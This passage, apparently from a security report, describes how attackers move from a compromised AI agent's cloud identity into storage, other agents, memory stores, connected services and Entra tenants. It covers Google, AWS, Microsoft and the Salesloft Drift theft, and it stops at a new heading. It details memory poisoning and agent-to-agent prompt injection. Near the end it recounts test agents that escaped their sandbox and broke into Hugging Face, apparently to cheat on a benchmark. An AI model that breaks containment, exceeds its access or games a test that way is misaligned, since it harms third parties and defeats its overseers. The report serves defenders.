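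Unit 42 still calls broad default permissions "a dangerous security flaw by design", and argues that people can read about a behaviour without seeing what it means for their security. Both companies sell products that find excessive permissions, so they gain when customers worry about such permissions. But their technical findings support each other, and Google hasn't disputed the access they describe. They still disagree with Google about who should act. Google's approach requires each customer to learn that the account exists, understand its role and replace it. Small teams trying out their first agent are the most likely to keep the default instead.

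### Reading Google's images and altering them

Unit 42 also asked Google whether an attacker could change the images that the platform uses in production. If so, the platform would pull a changed image the next time it started an agent for another customer, and one compromised agent could lead to a supply chain attack on everyone who uses the service.

Google replied that strong controls that nobody can override prevent the service agent from altering production images. Unit 42 accepted this and reported that Google's design blocks such an attack.

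The main evidence here is Google's own statement. Unit 42 says it reviewed the question with Google's security team, and doesn't describe trying to write to the repositories itself. Its observations are consistent with Google's answer, since it obtained everything on Google's side by reading and was denied access to the restricted bucket. Google's assurance also covers only production images and this one account. It doesn't make the reading harmless, but the reading alone didn't give the researchers any other customer's data.

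### What has changed since

Google has since made agent identity easier to choose but hasn't made it the default. Agent identity is a safer kind of account that belongs to one agent, and its tokens stop working outside that agent's runtime.

In early April 2026, days after Unit 42's study, Google gave mixed advice about agent identity. The April version of Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* recommended it but labelled it a preview, while Google Cloud's page about the feature recommended it only for test environments. On 22 April, when Google renamed Vertex AI, it announced that agent identity was generally available for Agent Runtime, the new name for Agent Engine, and in preview for the wider platform. One of Google's access guides still labels the feature a preview, but that label is probably out of date or refers to parts that Google hasn't finished.

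By August, an agent with its own identity started with two narrow roles. One lets it write logs and call language models. The other limits it to its own conversations, memories and sandboxes, the isolated environments where it can run code. Google Cloud lists no storage access among these basic permissions. Neither the retailer's sales agent nor a thief controlling it could open any bucket until someone granted the agent access to the sales files. The agent couldn't read other agents' conversations either.

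Developers still have to ask for this. The August guide listed the same Reasoning Engine Service Agent as an agent's default account. The release notes up to 23 November 2026 don't appear to include any change to the default.

It is less clear whether the default account can still read every bucket. Google's setup guide refers customers to a separate list for the role's current permissions, so it doesn't show whether Google has removed any since March. Google did change how the Agent Development Kit deploys agents, and Unit 42 warns that its original code may no longer work, but it doesn't say that the change narrowed the account's permissions.

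Replacing the default with a custom account also takes care. Google says a custom account will probably need the Agent Platform User role, which it also tells developers to get so that they can use Agent Runtime. An agent with that role on the whole project may be able to do much of what a developer can do on the platform. If that includes updating other agents, someone who took over the retailer's sales agent could follow XM Cyber's path from there, even though its account could read only one bucket.

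## From one agent to the other agents in the account: Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

On Google's platform, researchers used one agent's token to open the customer's storage and some of Google's own files. On Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which AWS released as a preview in July 2025, they got from one agent to the customer's other agents. In April 2026, Unit 42 published a study of the identity that an AWS quick-start tool created for new agents. Anyone who controlled one such agent could download the other agents' code, read and change their memory, send them instructions and run code in any code interpreter. In June, Torkura (2026) reported in *AgentCore or AgentSore* that the security company Mitigant had tried all four attacks on its own test agents.

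### The parts of an AgentCore agent

Amazon and Google use the words "account" and "role" differently. An AWS account is a container for a customer's resources, much like a Google Cloud project. An AWS role is an identity that a program can act under, whereas a Google Cloud role is a set of permissions.

An AgentCore agent runs in a runtime, where AWS gives each session its own microVM (a small virtual machine) and destroys it when the session ends. The agent's code usually comes as a container image, which the customer keeps in a repository in AWS's image registry. The agent's memory store is outside the runtime, so later sessions can use what the agent recorded in earlier ones. A code interpreter runs in a separate microVM and can have its own role. The agent does everything else in AWS under its execution role.

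The attacks in this section use requests that the execution role permits, without breaking out of a microVM. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, any code inside the microVM can get the role's credentials from the metadata service. Moses notes that the role's permissions apply to everything the agent does, and that the runtime's settings offer no way to narrow them for a single call.

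### The role that the toolkit wrote

The AgentCore starter toolkit is a command-line program that sets up a new agent. It could create the runtime, memory store, image repository and execution role, so a developer could run an agent without learning how any of them worked. The toolkit created the execution role unless the developer supplied one. In September 2025, AWS's *Get started with the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore starter toolkit* mentioned custom roles under "Advanced options (optional)".

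A role's policy consists of statements that pair actions with the resources they apply to. A statement can name one resource or use an asterisk, which stands for any name. Suppose the retailer runs three agents on AgentCore, one for sales questions, one for staff matters and one that orders from suppliers. A narrow statement for the sales agent would let it read only its own memory store. The toolkit's statement used an asterisk, so the sales agent could read any memory store in the AWS account. The toolkit also used asterisks for image repositories, code interpreters and agent runtimes.

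The toolkit also named each role after its agent, so the retailer's three agents would normally have three roles. Separate roles would usually be an improvement over the default setting on Google's platform, where agents share one service agent. Here they made little difference, because each role covered the resources of all three agents.

The toolkit's role mainly gave access to other agents and to images, whereas Google's default account could read every bucket in the project. Neither Unit 42 nor Torkura lists storage buckets or databases among the things the role could access directly. Unit 42's name for the problem, "Agent God Mode", suggests control over the whole AWS account, which is more than the published statements describe.

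### Downloading other agents' images

Unit 42 used its test agent's role to get a login for the image registry, then downloaded another agent's image and could read all the files in it. At the retailer, a thief who controlled the sales agent could read the ordering agent's source code and settings, and any password a developer had left in its files.

The role also gave access to images unrelated to agents. If the retailer kept the software for its online shop in the same AWS account's registry, the thief could download that too.

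Like Google's service agent, the execution role probably needs some access to images so that the platform can start the agent. Access to one repository would be enough, but the toolkit's role covered every repository.

### Reading and altering memory

The role allowed an agent to read and write any memory store, but a request must include the store's identifier. In Unit 42's test, the identifier was the agent's name followed by ten random-looking characters. An attacker who had taken over the sales agent would not normally know the identifier of the ordering agent's store.

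Unit 42 found the memory identifier in a text file of settings inside the downloaded image. An attacker could therefore download the ordering agent's image, look up the identifier and open the agent's memory.

The identifier may be an even weaker barrier. Torkura shows log entries from Mitigant's test that include a request to list the account's memory stores, but does not say which identity sent it. If the toolkit's role allows that request, an attacker might not need the image to find the identifier.

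Unit 42 shows the download and the recovered identifier, and describes reading and changing the memory as possible next steps for an attacker. Mitigant carried out both of those steps. One request returned the victim agent's conversation history, including credentials for live services, revenue figures, customer-support conversations and identity checks. Mitigant had set up the victim itself, so the records were presumably invented, but people do type this kind of information into agents.

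Mitigant then added an entry to the victim's memory. AgentCore turns raw conversation entries into longer-lived records, which the agent uses in later sessions. Torkura reports that this process turned the added entry into an instruction to leak data in every future reply. He doesn't say which model the victim used or how often the model followed the instruction. An instruction planted in memory is a form of prompt injection, so the model may ignore it.

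#### Why altered memory outlasts the intrusion

The usual ways of removing an attacker don't remove what the attacker wrote to memory. Suppose the retailer discovers the thief in the sales agent, shuts that agent down, deletes its role and deploys a clean copy. The thief loses access, but the false entry stays in the ordering agent's memory store. Redeploying the ordering agent doesn't remove the entry either, because the agent's memory is separate from its image and runtime.

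This matters more because AWS destroys each microVM when its session ends. Malicious code running in the ordering agent's runtime would disappear with the session, but a false memory comes back in the next one. The agent's own files would show nothing wrong, and AWS's logs can record that someone wrote to the memory without showing the text.

Unit 42's test agent had a 30-day memory retention period. Neither Unit 42 nor Torkura says whether that limit also applies to the longer-lived records AgentCore makes from the raw entries. To clean up properly, the retailer would need to find out which memory stores the sales agent's role had written to and inspect each one.

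### Borrowing a code interpreter's role

Researchers knew about the interpreter problem before Unit 42 examined the toolkit. *AWS AgentCore*, an analysis that the cloud security company Sonrai Security wrote after the July 2025 preview, covers who can use an interpreter and what they gain from it. AWS provides a default interpreter with no credentials of its own. Customers can also create their own interpreters and give them a role, for example so that code can read files from storage.

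Code in a custom interpreter runs with the interpreter's permissions, whoever sent it. Sonrai Security sent code to one and confirmed that it ran under the interpreter's role. It concluded that anyone who can call such an interpreter effectively has that role. An employee or a program with the right permission can send code directly, without going through an agent.

The interpreter's network setting only partly limits the attack. In Public mode, the code could do anything in AWS that the role allowed. In Sandbox mode, requests to many AWS services failed, but several storage operations still worked, which may be enough for an attacker who wants the files in a bucket.

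This is a known type of weakness, similar to the altered Lambda function in the intrusion that Sysdig described. The toolkit's role made the weakness easier to exploit because it covered every interpreter in the AWS account. An attacker in the retailer's sales agent could look for an interpreter that the finance team had created, send it code and read the payroll files through it.

That works only if such an interpreter exists. If the retailer has only the default one, the attacker gains nothing. BeyondTrust, another security company that reached the same result as Sonrai Security, reports in *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* that a custom interpreter without a role doesn't help the attacker either. An interpreter whose role allows less than the sales agent's own is also useless. Torkura acknowledges that the escalation "is not automatic" and depends on finding a more capable role. Mitigant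 included the interpreter in its test, but Torkura doesn't describe the interpreter's role or any access the attacker gained through it.

### Calling other agents

The toolkit's role also allowed an agent to call any other agent and send it any prompt. The second agent acts under its own role, with its own tools and memory, and returns its answer to the caller. An attacker who had compromised the retailer's sales agent could ask the staff agent for someone's salary or tell the ordering agent to place an order.

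The thief can only influence the second agent, so the thief can do only what that agent's tools allow, and its model may refuse. But the prompt arrives through the channel for ordinary requests, so the second agent has less reason to distrust it than an instruction hidden in an e-mail. If it complies, it becomes a confused deputy, using its own permissions on behalf of the first agent.

Some agents would reject the call. The owner of an AgentCore agent chooses whether callers identify themselves with an AWS identity or with a sign-in token from an outside identity provider, and an agent can't accept both. If the staff agent accepts only employees' sign-in tokens, it will reject a call made with the sales agent's role.

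AWS advises that an agent's role should have no more privileges than anyone who can call the agent, so that callers can't gain privileges through the agent. The toolkit's role lets every agent call every other, so with that role the rule holds only if all the agents have the same permissions.

BeyondTrust describes a related but more dangerous permission that lets its holder run commands as root in another agent's runtime, bypassing the model and its safeguards, and read the credentials of that agent's role. It isn't among the four permissions that Torkura lists for the toolkit's role, but AWS's ready-made policy for full access to AgentCore includes it. A developer who attaches that policy to an agent to get past an error message therefore gives that agent access to the other agents' runtimes and credentials.

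### What the tests establish

Mitigant's test used two agents in one AWS account. It attached the toolkit's role to one and used that agent to attack the other. The run took about four minutes, with less than a minute for the attacks and most of the rest for setting up the agents. Like Unit 42's test on Google's platform, the test began with a malicious agent already in place.

| Path | What the attacker gains | What else the attacker needs | Who tested it |
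|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Code and settings of other agents, and other software in the registry | Nothing | Unit 42, Torkura |
| Memory | Past conversations, and influence over later ones | The store's identifier | Unit 42 recovered the identifier; Torkura read and altered the memory |
| Code interpreter | The interpreter's permissions | An interpreter with a more capable role | Sonrai Security and BeyondTrust, without the toolkit's role; Torkura |
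| Calling agents | Influence over another agent's tools | An agent that accepts AWS identities and follows the prompt | Torkura |

Mitigant, like Unit 42's owner, sells security products, and its article advertises the attack simulation it describes. This commercial interest probably affects the language more than the facts, because AWS has agreed that the role was too broad. Neither company reports a real intrusion that used these paths. Torkura writes that the exposure in live systems is real, but doesn't say how many customers left the role in place.

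### AWS's answer

Unit 42 reported the role to AWS on 17 November 2025, and AWS sent its explanation on 28 January 2026. AWS said the generated roles have a flat permission structure, do not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing. For new projects, it now recommends a different program, the AgentCore CLI.

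AWS's default role is easier to defend than Google's default service agent. The toolkit created the role in the customer's own AWS account, where an administrator can read and edit it, whereas customers can easily overlook Google's service agent. AWS's rules also make customers responsible for managing access, and a tool for first experiments is more useful if those experiments work. The warning is also clear.

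The new warning reaches only people who read it, though, and a developer who set up an agent in 2025 had no particular reason to return to the documentation in 2026. The warning also doesn't change roles that already exist. Test agents tend to become production agents gradually, as colleagues start to rely on them, and nothing in that process forces anyone to replace the role.

The toolkit's guide didn't make the choice obvious either. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* presents the automatic role under the words "Instant Setup". Its sample policy covers every image repository in the account but has no statements about memory, interpreters or other agents. A developer who checked this page before using the toolkit would learn about only one of the four paths.

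More seriously, AWS's "development and testing only" advice doesn't protect production agents in the same account. Suppose the retailer follows it and writes a narrow role for its ordering agent. A trainee then tries out the toolkit in the same AWS account and leaves the test agent running. The test agent's role covers the ordering agent's image, memory and runtime, so anyone who takes over the test agent can attack the ordering agent. The ordering agent's narrow role doesn't prevent this, because it limits only what that agent can do. The advice is safe only if the retailer keeps its experiments in a separate AWS account or blocks other agents' access to the ordering agent's resources.

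AWS now offers a way to block some of that access. In 2025 Sonrai Security complained that AgentCore had no resource policies, which are rules attached to a resource that set who may use it. AWS's *Resource-based policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* now lists runtimes and memory stores among the resources that can have them. Memory stores had been added by late March 2026, according to Jinno's *I tried the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory that now supports resource-based policies*. Code interpreters are still not on the list. If the ordering agent's memory has a policy that merely allows the ordering agent, the trainee's test agent can still get in, because its own role grants access and nothing denies it. The owner has to explicitly deny everyone else.

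A narrower default was possible, at least for images. *Runtime Permissions* shows developers how to limit a production agent to its own repository, which in the example is named after the agent. The toolkit already had that name, so it could have written the narrower statement itself. Calls between agents are harder to restrict by default, because the toolkit has no way to determine which agents a developer wants to work together. With a narrow default, some first attempts would fail until the developer named the other agents, and AWS evidently preferred to avoid that.

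In June 2026 AWS gave much the same warning about the toolkit's replacement, the AgentCore CLI, describing the policies it creates as broad and unsuitable for production. By December, AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* advised developers to use broad deployment permissions only for development and testing. Its sample execution role contained no statements about memory, interpreters or calls to other agents, an improvement on the role the toolkit generated, but it still allowed an agent to download images from every repository in the AWS account. The guide doesn't list the permissions that the new tool gives an agent, so customers have to check the role in their own account.

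### From a worker to its orchestrator

Moving from one part of an agent system to another doesn't require a cloud role. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 open-source agents for penetration testing. These systems usually have an orchestrator, which runs the language model and holds its API keys, and a worker, which carries out the commands the model requests. Because the worker interacts with the outside world, designers often isolate it in a container.

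The attacker in this study controls the system that the agent is testing. Pasquini and colleagues set up decoy servers with encrypted files that seemed to hold passwords or other valuable data, next to the program needed to open them. The agents downloaded the program, inspected it and ran it, which let the researchers run code on the worker. The attack worked in 176 of 180 runs, across six leading language models and the rebuilt prompts and tools of ten of the agents. In the other four, the model refused to start the penetration test.

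The researchers reached the orchestrator from the worker in two main ways: through shared files and through weak network separation. In PentestGPT, the worker could change a settings file that the orchestrating program read each time it started, so an attacker could make that program run their code. In RedAmon, the worker was on the same internal network as a service that managed other containers and accepted requests without sign-in.

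The AIRecon case closely resembles one agent calling another on AgentCore. AIRecon's orchestrator ran directly on the operator's computer and accepted chat messages without a sign-in, and the worker could reach it over the network. An attacker on the worker could send the model a message asking it to run code. The model treated the message as a request from its user, and the code ran on the operator's computer.

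The researchers obtained secrets such as API keys in 11 of the 12 systems. In 10 they gained lasting access by changing the system's code or settings. In 10 they gained some form of access to the operator's computer from the agent's environment, and in 8 of those they could run any code there. The study doesn't count how often the worker reached the orchestrator, and that number can't be inferred from these figures. Three of the systems had no isolation, so controlling the worker meant controlling the computer. Others ran the worker and the orchestrator in the same container.

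Seven of the systems had safeguards, such as lists of forbidden commands or websites. None stopped an attacker who could run code on the worker, because the safeguards checked the model's requests and the attacker's commands never passed through the model.

These results don't carry over directly to a company's sales agent. Penetration-testing tools need unusual privileges because some send specially crafted network traffic, and they are designed to handle hostile systems. Pasquini and three of his co-authors also work for Cracken, which sells its own security-testing platform. But they ran each system with its optional protections switched on, and the results varied with the design. In one system, STRIX, they could run code on the worker but found no reliable way to steal secrets, gain lasting access or reach the operator's computer.

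Pasquini and colleagues propose stricter separation between worker and orchestrator, but they have no comparable remedy for poisoned memory, which they call an open problem. A person can approve rare events, such as adding a skill to an agent. Agents write to memory far too often for that, and the researchers know of no automatic check that can reliably replace human judgment. They suggest sharing as little memory as possible between jobs, but this would make an agent much less useful if its main purpose is to remember customers.

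## From the agent to connected business services

The access that researchers gained through Google's and Amazon's agents was almost entirely limited to those clouds. Unit 42's token, for example, couldn't open Gmail or Google Drive, because nobody had granted its account access there. Companies grant such access when they connect an agent to their e-mail, customer records, shared documents, code or data warehouse, so an attacker who controls the agent may then reach services outside the cloud account where it runs.

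### What a connection leaves behind

A connector is ready-made code that links an agent to an outside service and signs in there. If the retailer wants its sales agent to look up customers in Salesforce, where companies keep customer and sales records, an employee signs in and agrees to the access. Salesforce then issues an access token and a refresh token, which the connector uses to get new access tokens without asking the employee again. Other services issue an API key instead.

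The connector has to keep the refresh token or key after a conversation ends, because the agent may need it at night or three weeks later. Amazon's AgentCore destroys an agent's microVM when a session ends, but this doesn't cancel a Salesforce token stored elsewhere. That token can keep working until it expires or someone revokes it, and people forget to revoke tokens. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio agent security* (2026) lists unused connections and agents whose owners have left the company among ten common mistakes. A published agent that nobody uses can still receive requests.

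Connections also tend to allow more access than a single task needs. A developer usually sets up a connection once to cover every question the agent might get, and broad access often takes less work. For example, a customer can limit Amazon's connector for SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, to selected sites, but according to AWS, an administrator must then grant access to each site separately.

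### Three ways to exploit a connection

An attacker needs only influence over the agent to get it to use the connector for them, but they can do only what the connector's functions allow, and the model may refuse. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes such a test on an agent built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents with little or no programming. Through prompt injection, the researchers got the agent to reveal credit-card details and book a trip for $0. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* attributes this to ambiguous actions, such as one for getting an item, and to overly broad rights to update records.

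An attacker who steals the stored credential can contact the service directly, without the limits that the developer built into the agent. The retailer's agent might show one customer at a time, while its Salesforce token lets the holder export the whole customer list. To get the token, the attacker has to break into the place where the agent or its supplier stores it.

The data may also contain passwords and keys for other systems. Cloud Security Alliance's *SecretPoint* shows how they can end up there without anyone deciding to share them. A developer saves a settings file containing a token to a Windows desktop. Microsoft's OneDrive automatically copies the file to SharePoint, where an administrator, or an attacker with an administrator's rights, can read the token. Projects on code hosts such as GitHub may also hold publishing tokens, which let anyone who has them release new versions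 of software.

| What the attacker uses | What limits the harm | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and its connector | The connector's functions, and whether the model complies | Shutting down the agent or the connector |
| The stored credential | The rights attached to the credential | Revoking it at the connected service |
| Credentials found in the data | The rights attached to each one | Finding and replacing every exposed credential |

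### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Customers connected Drift to Salesforce, e-mail and other services, and Salesloft stored the tokens for these connections. In August 2025 an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from many of those customers.

#### How the attacker got the tokens

The attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They downloaded the contents of several code repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are jobs that GitHub runs automatically. The Hacker News (2025) reports that investigators found only limited reconnaissance in the Salesloft and Drift applications during those months.

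The attacker then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account or the AWS environment, or why the company kept the tokens there. The downloaded code may have contained a credential for AWS, but Salesloft has published nothing that confirms this.

#### What the attacker did with them

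Google, which tracks the attacker as UNC6395, gives the fullest account of the next stage. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker used the tokens against Salesforce customers from 8 August until at least 18 August. The attacker counted each company's customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, and exported large amounts of data. One published query requested users' names, e-mail addresses and job titles, and another requested up to 10,000 support cases.

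Larsen and colleagues believe the main aim was to collect credentials. The attacker searched the copied data for AWS access keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data warehouse. People sometimes paste login details into support cases when they ask for help. A Drift token could therefore give an attacker access to a company's customer records, and credentials in those records could give access to its cloud account, even if Drift had no connection to that account. In its description of the attack, Google doesn't say how many working credentials the attacker found or whether they used any.

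The attacker also had tokens for Drift Email, which connects to customers' mailboxes, and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens gave access only to accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift, not to the company's other mailboxes.

#### How the companies responded

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. That closed the route into Salesforce but did not disable any AWS key or password the attacker had already copied from the data. Google therefore advised customers to search their own records for exposed credentials and replace them. The attacker had deleted the query jobs they ran, but Salesforce's logs survived, so customers could still check them for evidence.

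Google's first warning, on 26 August, was too narrow because it repeated Salesloft's view that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later, after finding the e-mail access, Google told all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised.

Google's threat researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Some of these probably lost nothing. By September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed an impact, though others may have been affected without saying so. The harm also varied. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, found that the attacker had not touched its Salesforce records but that one e-mail account had been exposed through Drift Email.

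#### Why one company's loss spread

Drift held tokens for all these customers in one place, so the attacker had to break into only one company instead of hundreds. The customers' passwords and sign-in checks gave no protection, because each token represented consent that the customer had already given. Google found no flaw in the core Salesforce platform, which was accepting valid tokens from an application its customers had approved.

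The technical separation between Salesloft's and Drift's systems may have prevented a worse breach. Mandiant, a Google-owned investigation company that Salesloft hired, verified the separation and supported the conclusion that the incident was contained, according to Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*. Mandiant's staff also helped write Google's account, so its findings and Google's account are not fully independent.

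The attacker apparently didn't manipulate Drift's language model, and the same theft could have happened to any product that stores its customers' tokens. AI agents add to this risk because they become more useful as customers connect more services, so agent vendors collect many tokens. In April 2026, the web-hosting company Vercel disclosed a similar breach in which, according to Varonis, a compromised AI tool exposed secrets from customers' environments.

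### Knowledge bases on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock can connect an agent to a knowledge base, a searchable collection of a company's documents. Bedrock reads the documents from a source such as SharePoint, Salesforce or a storage bucket, and indexes them in a data store. The data store is often a vector database, which finds passages close in meaning to a question. When an employee asks the agent something, Bedrock looks up relevant passages and gives them to the model.

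Bedrock needs a credential to read SharePoint. AWS's *Microsoft SharePoint* tells customers to store this credential in Secrets Manager, Amazon's store for passwords and keys, and to give the knowledge base's role the permissions it needs. This is sound because the agent never needs access to the credential. An attacker who can only influence the agent can ask for passages from the documents but can't sign in to SharePoint. The risk is that another identity in the AWS account can also read the secret.

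Shparaga, co-author of XM Cyber's study of Vertex AI, writes in The Hacker News (2026) that an attacker with permission to retrieve and decrypt the secret can take the credential and use the connected service directly. If that service is SharePoint, the attacker might be able to move into Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's user accounts and computers. XM Cyber describes its eight types of attack on Bedrock as validated, but Shparaga presents the step into Active Directory only as a possibility. If the documents come from a storage bucket, an attacker who can read the bucket can copy the original files without a secret.

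The data store is another target, particularly when it is a vector database run by an outside company, such as Pinecone or Redis Enterprise Cloud. Shparaga reports that an attacker with access to the stored credentials and a network connection to the database can gain full administrative control of the index. They could presumably then change the indexed passages as well as read them. The retailer's agent might then quote a false returns policy even though the document in SharePoint was still correct.

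#### Who can read the secret

In *Novel Bedrock Attack Techniques* (2026), Maya Parizer and Tal Peleg of the security company Varonis examine how an attacker might get to such a secret. Their example is a company whose agent runs on a cluster of machines in AWS, reaches Bedrock through the LiteLLM gateway and answers questions from SharePoint documents. The attack depends on excessive permissions somewhere around the agent. The account that the agent's program uses, or the role of the machine it runs on, might be able to read the secret. The application registered with Microsoft for the connection might also have more rights than it needs, so that a stolen credential opens more than the indexed documents.

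One recommended safeguard is a policy on the secret itself that explicitly denies access to everyone who doesn't need it. In AWS, an explicit denial overrides any permission that a role grants, so the agent can't read the secret even if a developer later gives it a role that is too broad.

The damage a stolen credential could do depends on the rights it carries. AWS lets customers choose whether search results respect each user's SharePoint permissions. With that setting on, an intern who asks the retailer's agent about salaries wouldn't get passages from the payroll folder. The setting probably wouldn't stop a thief who used the connector's credential to sign in to SharePoint directly, since the filter applies to searches of the knowledge base. Limiting the connector to selected sites would help in both situations. AWS's *Connect to Microsoft SharePoint for your knowledge base* also advises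 customers to replace credentials regularly and not to use one credential for several data sources.

#### Changing what sits between the agent and the service

Shparaga found that an attacker could also change Bedrock's settings so that the agent carried out the attack. An attacker who could edit an agent and add tools to it could attach their own code to a legitimate agent and use it to change a database. One who could edit a flow, a fixed sequence of steps for a task, could add a step that copies the inputs and outputs to their own storage, or change a step that enforces a business rule, such as a limit on refunds. An attacker who could change where Bedrock stores its record of prompts would receive every later prompt.

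Each of these attacks needs a specific permission that an ordinary agent does not need. The attacks are more likely to start from a stolen developer account or an overly broad role than from a hostile e-mail to the agent.

### Whose access a Microsoft agent uses

Microsoft's agents often connect to services through a person's account, so an agent can become a confused deputy that misuses the access of the employee who built it. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) warns that a user with few rights may call an agent that uses its creator's identity to access another service.

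Microsoft and a security researcher disagree about whose credentials Copilot Studio tools use by default. Microsoft writes that the tools use the end user's credentials, and that a warning appears when the maker, Microsoft's word for the person who builds the agent, chooses to use their own. Simon Maxwell-Stewart of BeyondTrust says in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that the default is the creator's credentials. Microsoft partly supports him by writing in the same article that certain tools use the maker's credentials by default. The default may depend on the tool, or may have changed, so an administrator can't safely assume either answer.

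Microsoft illustrates the problem with a help-desk agent. Its maker connects it to an internal customer database through an MCP tool, then turns off sign-in because only colleagues are supposed to use it. Microsoft says this simple agent contains more than half of the mistakes on its list of ten common ones. The list also includes writing passwords directly into an agent's definition and letting an agent choose who receives its e-mails. Microsoft says it sees these mistakes in real organisations but doesn't say how often.

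Agents can also use each other's connections. The Connected Agents feature in Copilot Studio lets one agent reuse another's capabilities, and Zenity Labs researchers showed that attackers could use it to trigger sensitive actions unnoticed. *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors* (Underhill, 2025) reports their advice to assume that anyone on the internet can use an agent with the feature switched on.

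Researchers appear to have published less about where a stolen token leads on Microsoft's platform than on Google's or Amazon's. One exception is Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF*, which describes a 2024 flaw in Copilot Studio. An attacker could get past the service's protection against request forgery, reach the metadata service and request tokens for managed identities, accounts whose credentials Microsoft manages. Customers shared the environment, so the flaw might have affected several of them. SpecterOps warns that an agent in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, may rely on an identity that is shared across its project and has extensive rights in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. This resembles Google's shared service agent.

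### Agent identities in Microsoft Entra

Entra, Microsoft's service for managing accounts and sign-ins, also has a kind of account for agents, called Entra Agent ID. Each agent identity is created from a template called a blueprint. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) explains that the blueprint holds the credentials and the agent identity holds the permissions. An attacker therefore can't sign in as an agent by adding a password to its identity, but anyone who has the blueprint's credential can sign in as any agent made from it.

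One blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026). A Microsoft tenant is one organisation's directory of accounts and is unrelated to Google's tenant projects. A software company can publish a blueprint in its tenant, and customers can create agents from it in their own tenants.

#### From a parent company to its subsidiary

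Datadog Security Labs demonstrated the danger with two test tenants, one for a parent company and one for a subsidiary. The attacker started with control of a parent-company user who had the Agent ID Administrator role, which allows its holder to manage agents and blueprints. The attacker then added their own credential to a blueprint. The blueprint had no agents in the parent's tenant, but the subsidiary had used it to create an agent that helped staff who were locked out of their accounts.

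The attacker used the new credential to get that agent's token in the subsidiary. The agent had permission to issue temporary passcodes for any user, so the attacker issued one for an account with the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in the tenant. With that passcode, the attacker signed in without the user's password or second sign-in check and took over the whole subsidiary.

Datadog's test shows a severe case because it used an agent with a very dangerous permission and an attacker who started with an administrator's account. Microsoft stops customers from giving agents many of the most powerful roles and permissions, including Global Administrator, but in July 2026 it still allowed the permission that Datadog used. An ordinary user's account may also be enough to start such an attack. According to Red Canary, an agent's listed owner can sign in as the agent and tamper with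 it, whatever other roles they have.

Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes a flaw that let holders of the Agent ID Administrator role make themselves owners of accounts that belonged to ordinary programs, add a credential and sign in as those programs. Silverfort found the problem on 24 February 2026, and Microsoft finished rolling out a fix on 9 April. About 99% of the customer tenants Silverfort examined had at least one program account with high privileges, but the role was not yet widely used, which probably limited the number of organisations at risk.

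#### Agents made from another company's blueprint

A customer who uses an outside company's blueprint depends on that company much as Drift's customers depended on Salesloft. Datadog Security Labs notes that the customer can't see or manage the blueprint's credentials. The customer can learn from sign-in logs that a blueprint uses a secret, but only after someone has signed in with it, so they can't see a credential that an attacker has added but not yet used. Datadog advises customers to create their own version of the blueprint where possible, which keeps the credentials in their own tenant. Where that isn't possible, they should treat every permission they give the agent as one given to the company that publishes the blueprint.

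## From one worker machine to whole clusters: Hugging Face, July 2026

Salesloft never fully explained how its attacker got from a code repository to customers' tokens. After an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, did explain how its attacker moved from one system to the next. Its account is probably the most detailed public record of AI agents moving through a company's cloud.

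The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Nobody had hijacked them, and Hugging Face didn't run them. Inside Hugging Face, they started with control of a worker program that processes datasets and, mostly by using one identity to obtain the next, gained administrator rights over whole clusters of machines. An attacker who controlled a company's own AI agent on a similar machine could try the same steps.

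### Who the intruders were

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a test based on the academic benchmark ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied their software packages. They then inferred that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions. Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

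Hugging Face published its full timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its companion page, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, replays 17,613 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, sorted into about 6,280 groups of related actions. The company calls these groups clusters, but they are unrelated to clusters of machines. The agents spent about two and a half of the four and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. They carried out 44% of the actions on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

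OpenAI later published a technical report from the intruders' side, which attributes most of the work to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' accounts largely agree, but they are not fully independent because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem (Fortune, 2026).

### A worker that opened strangers' files

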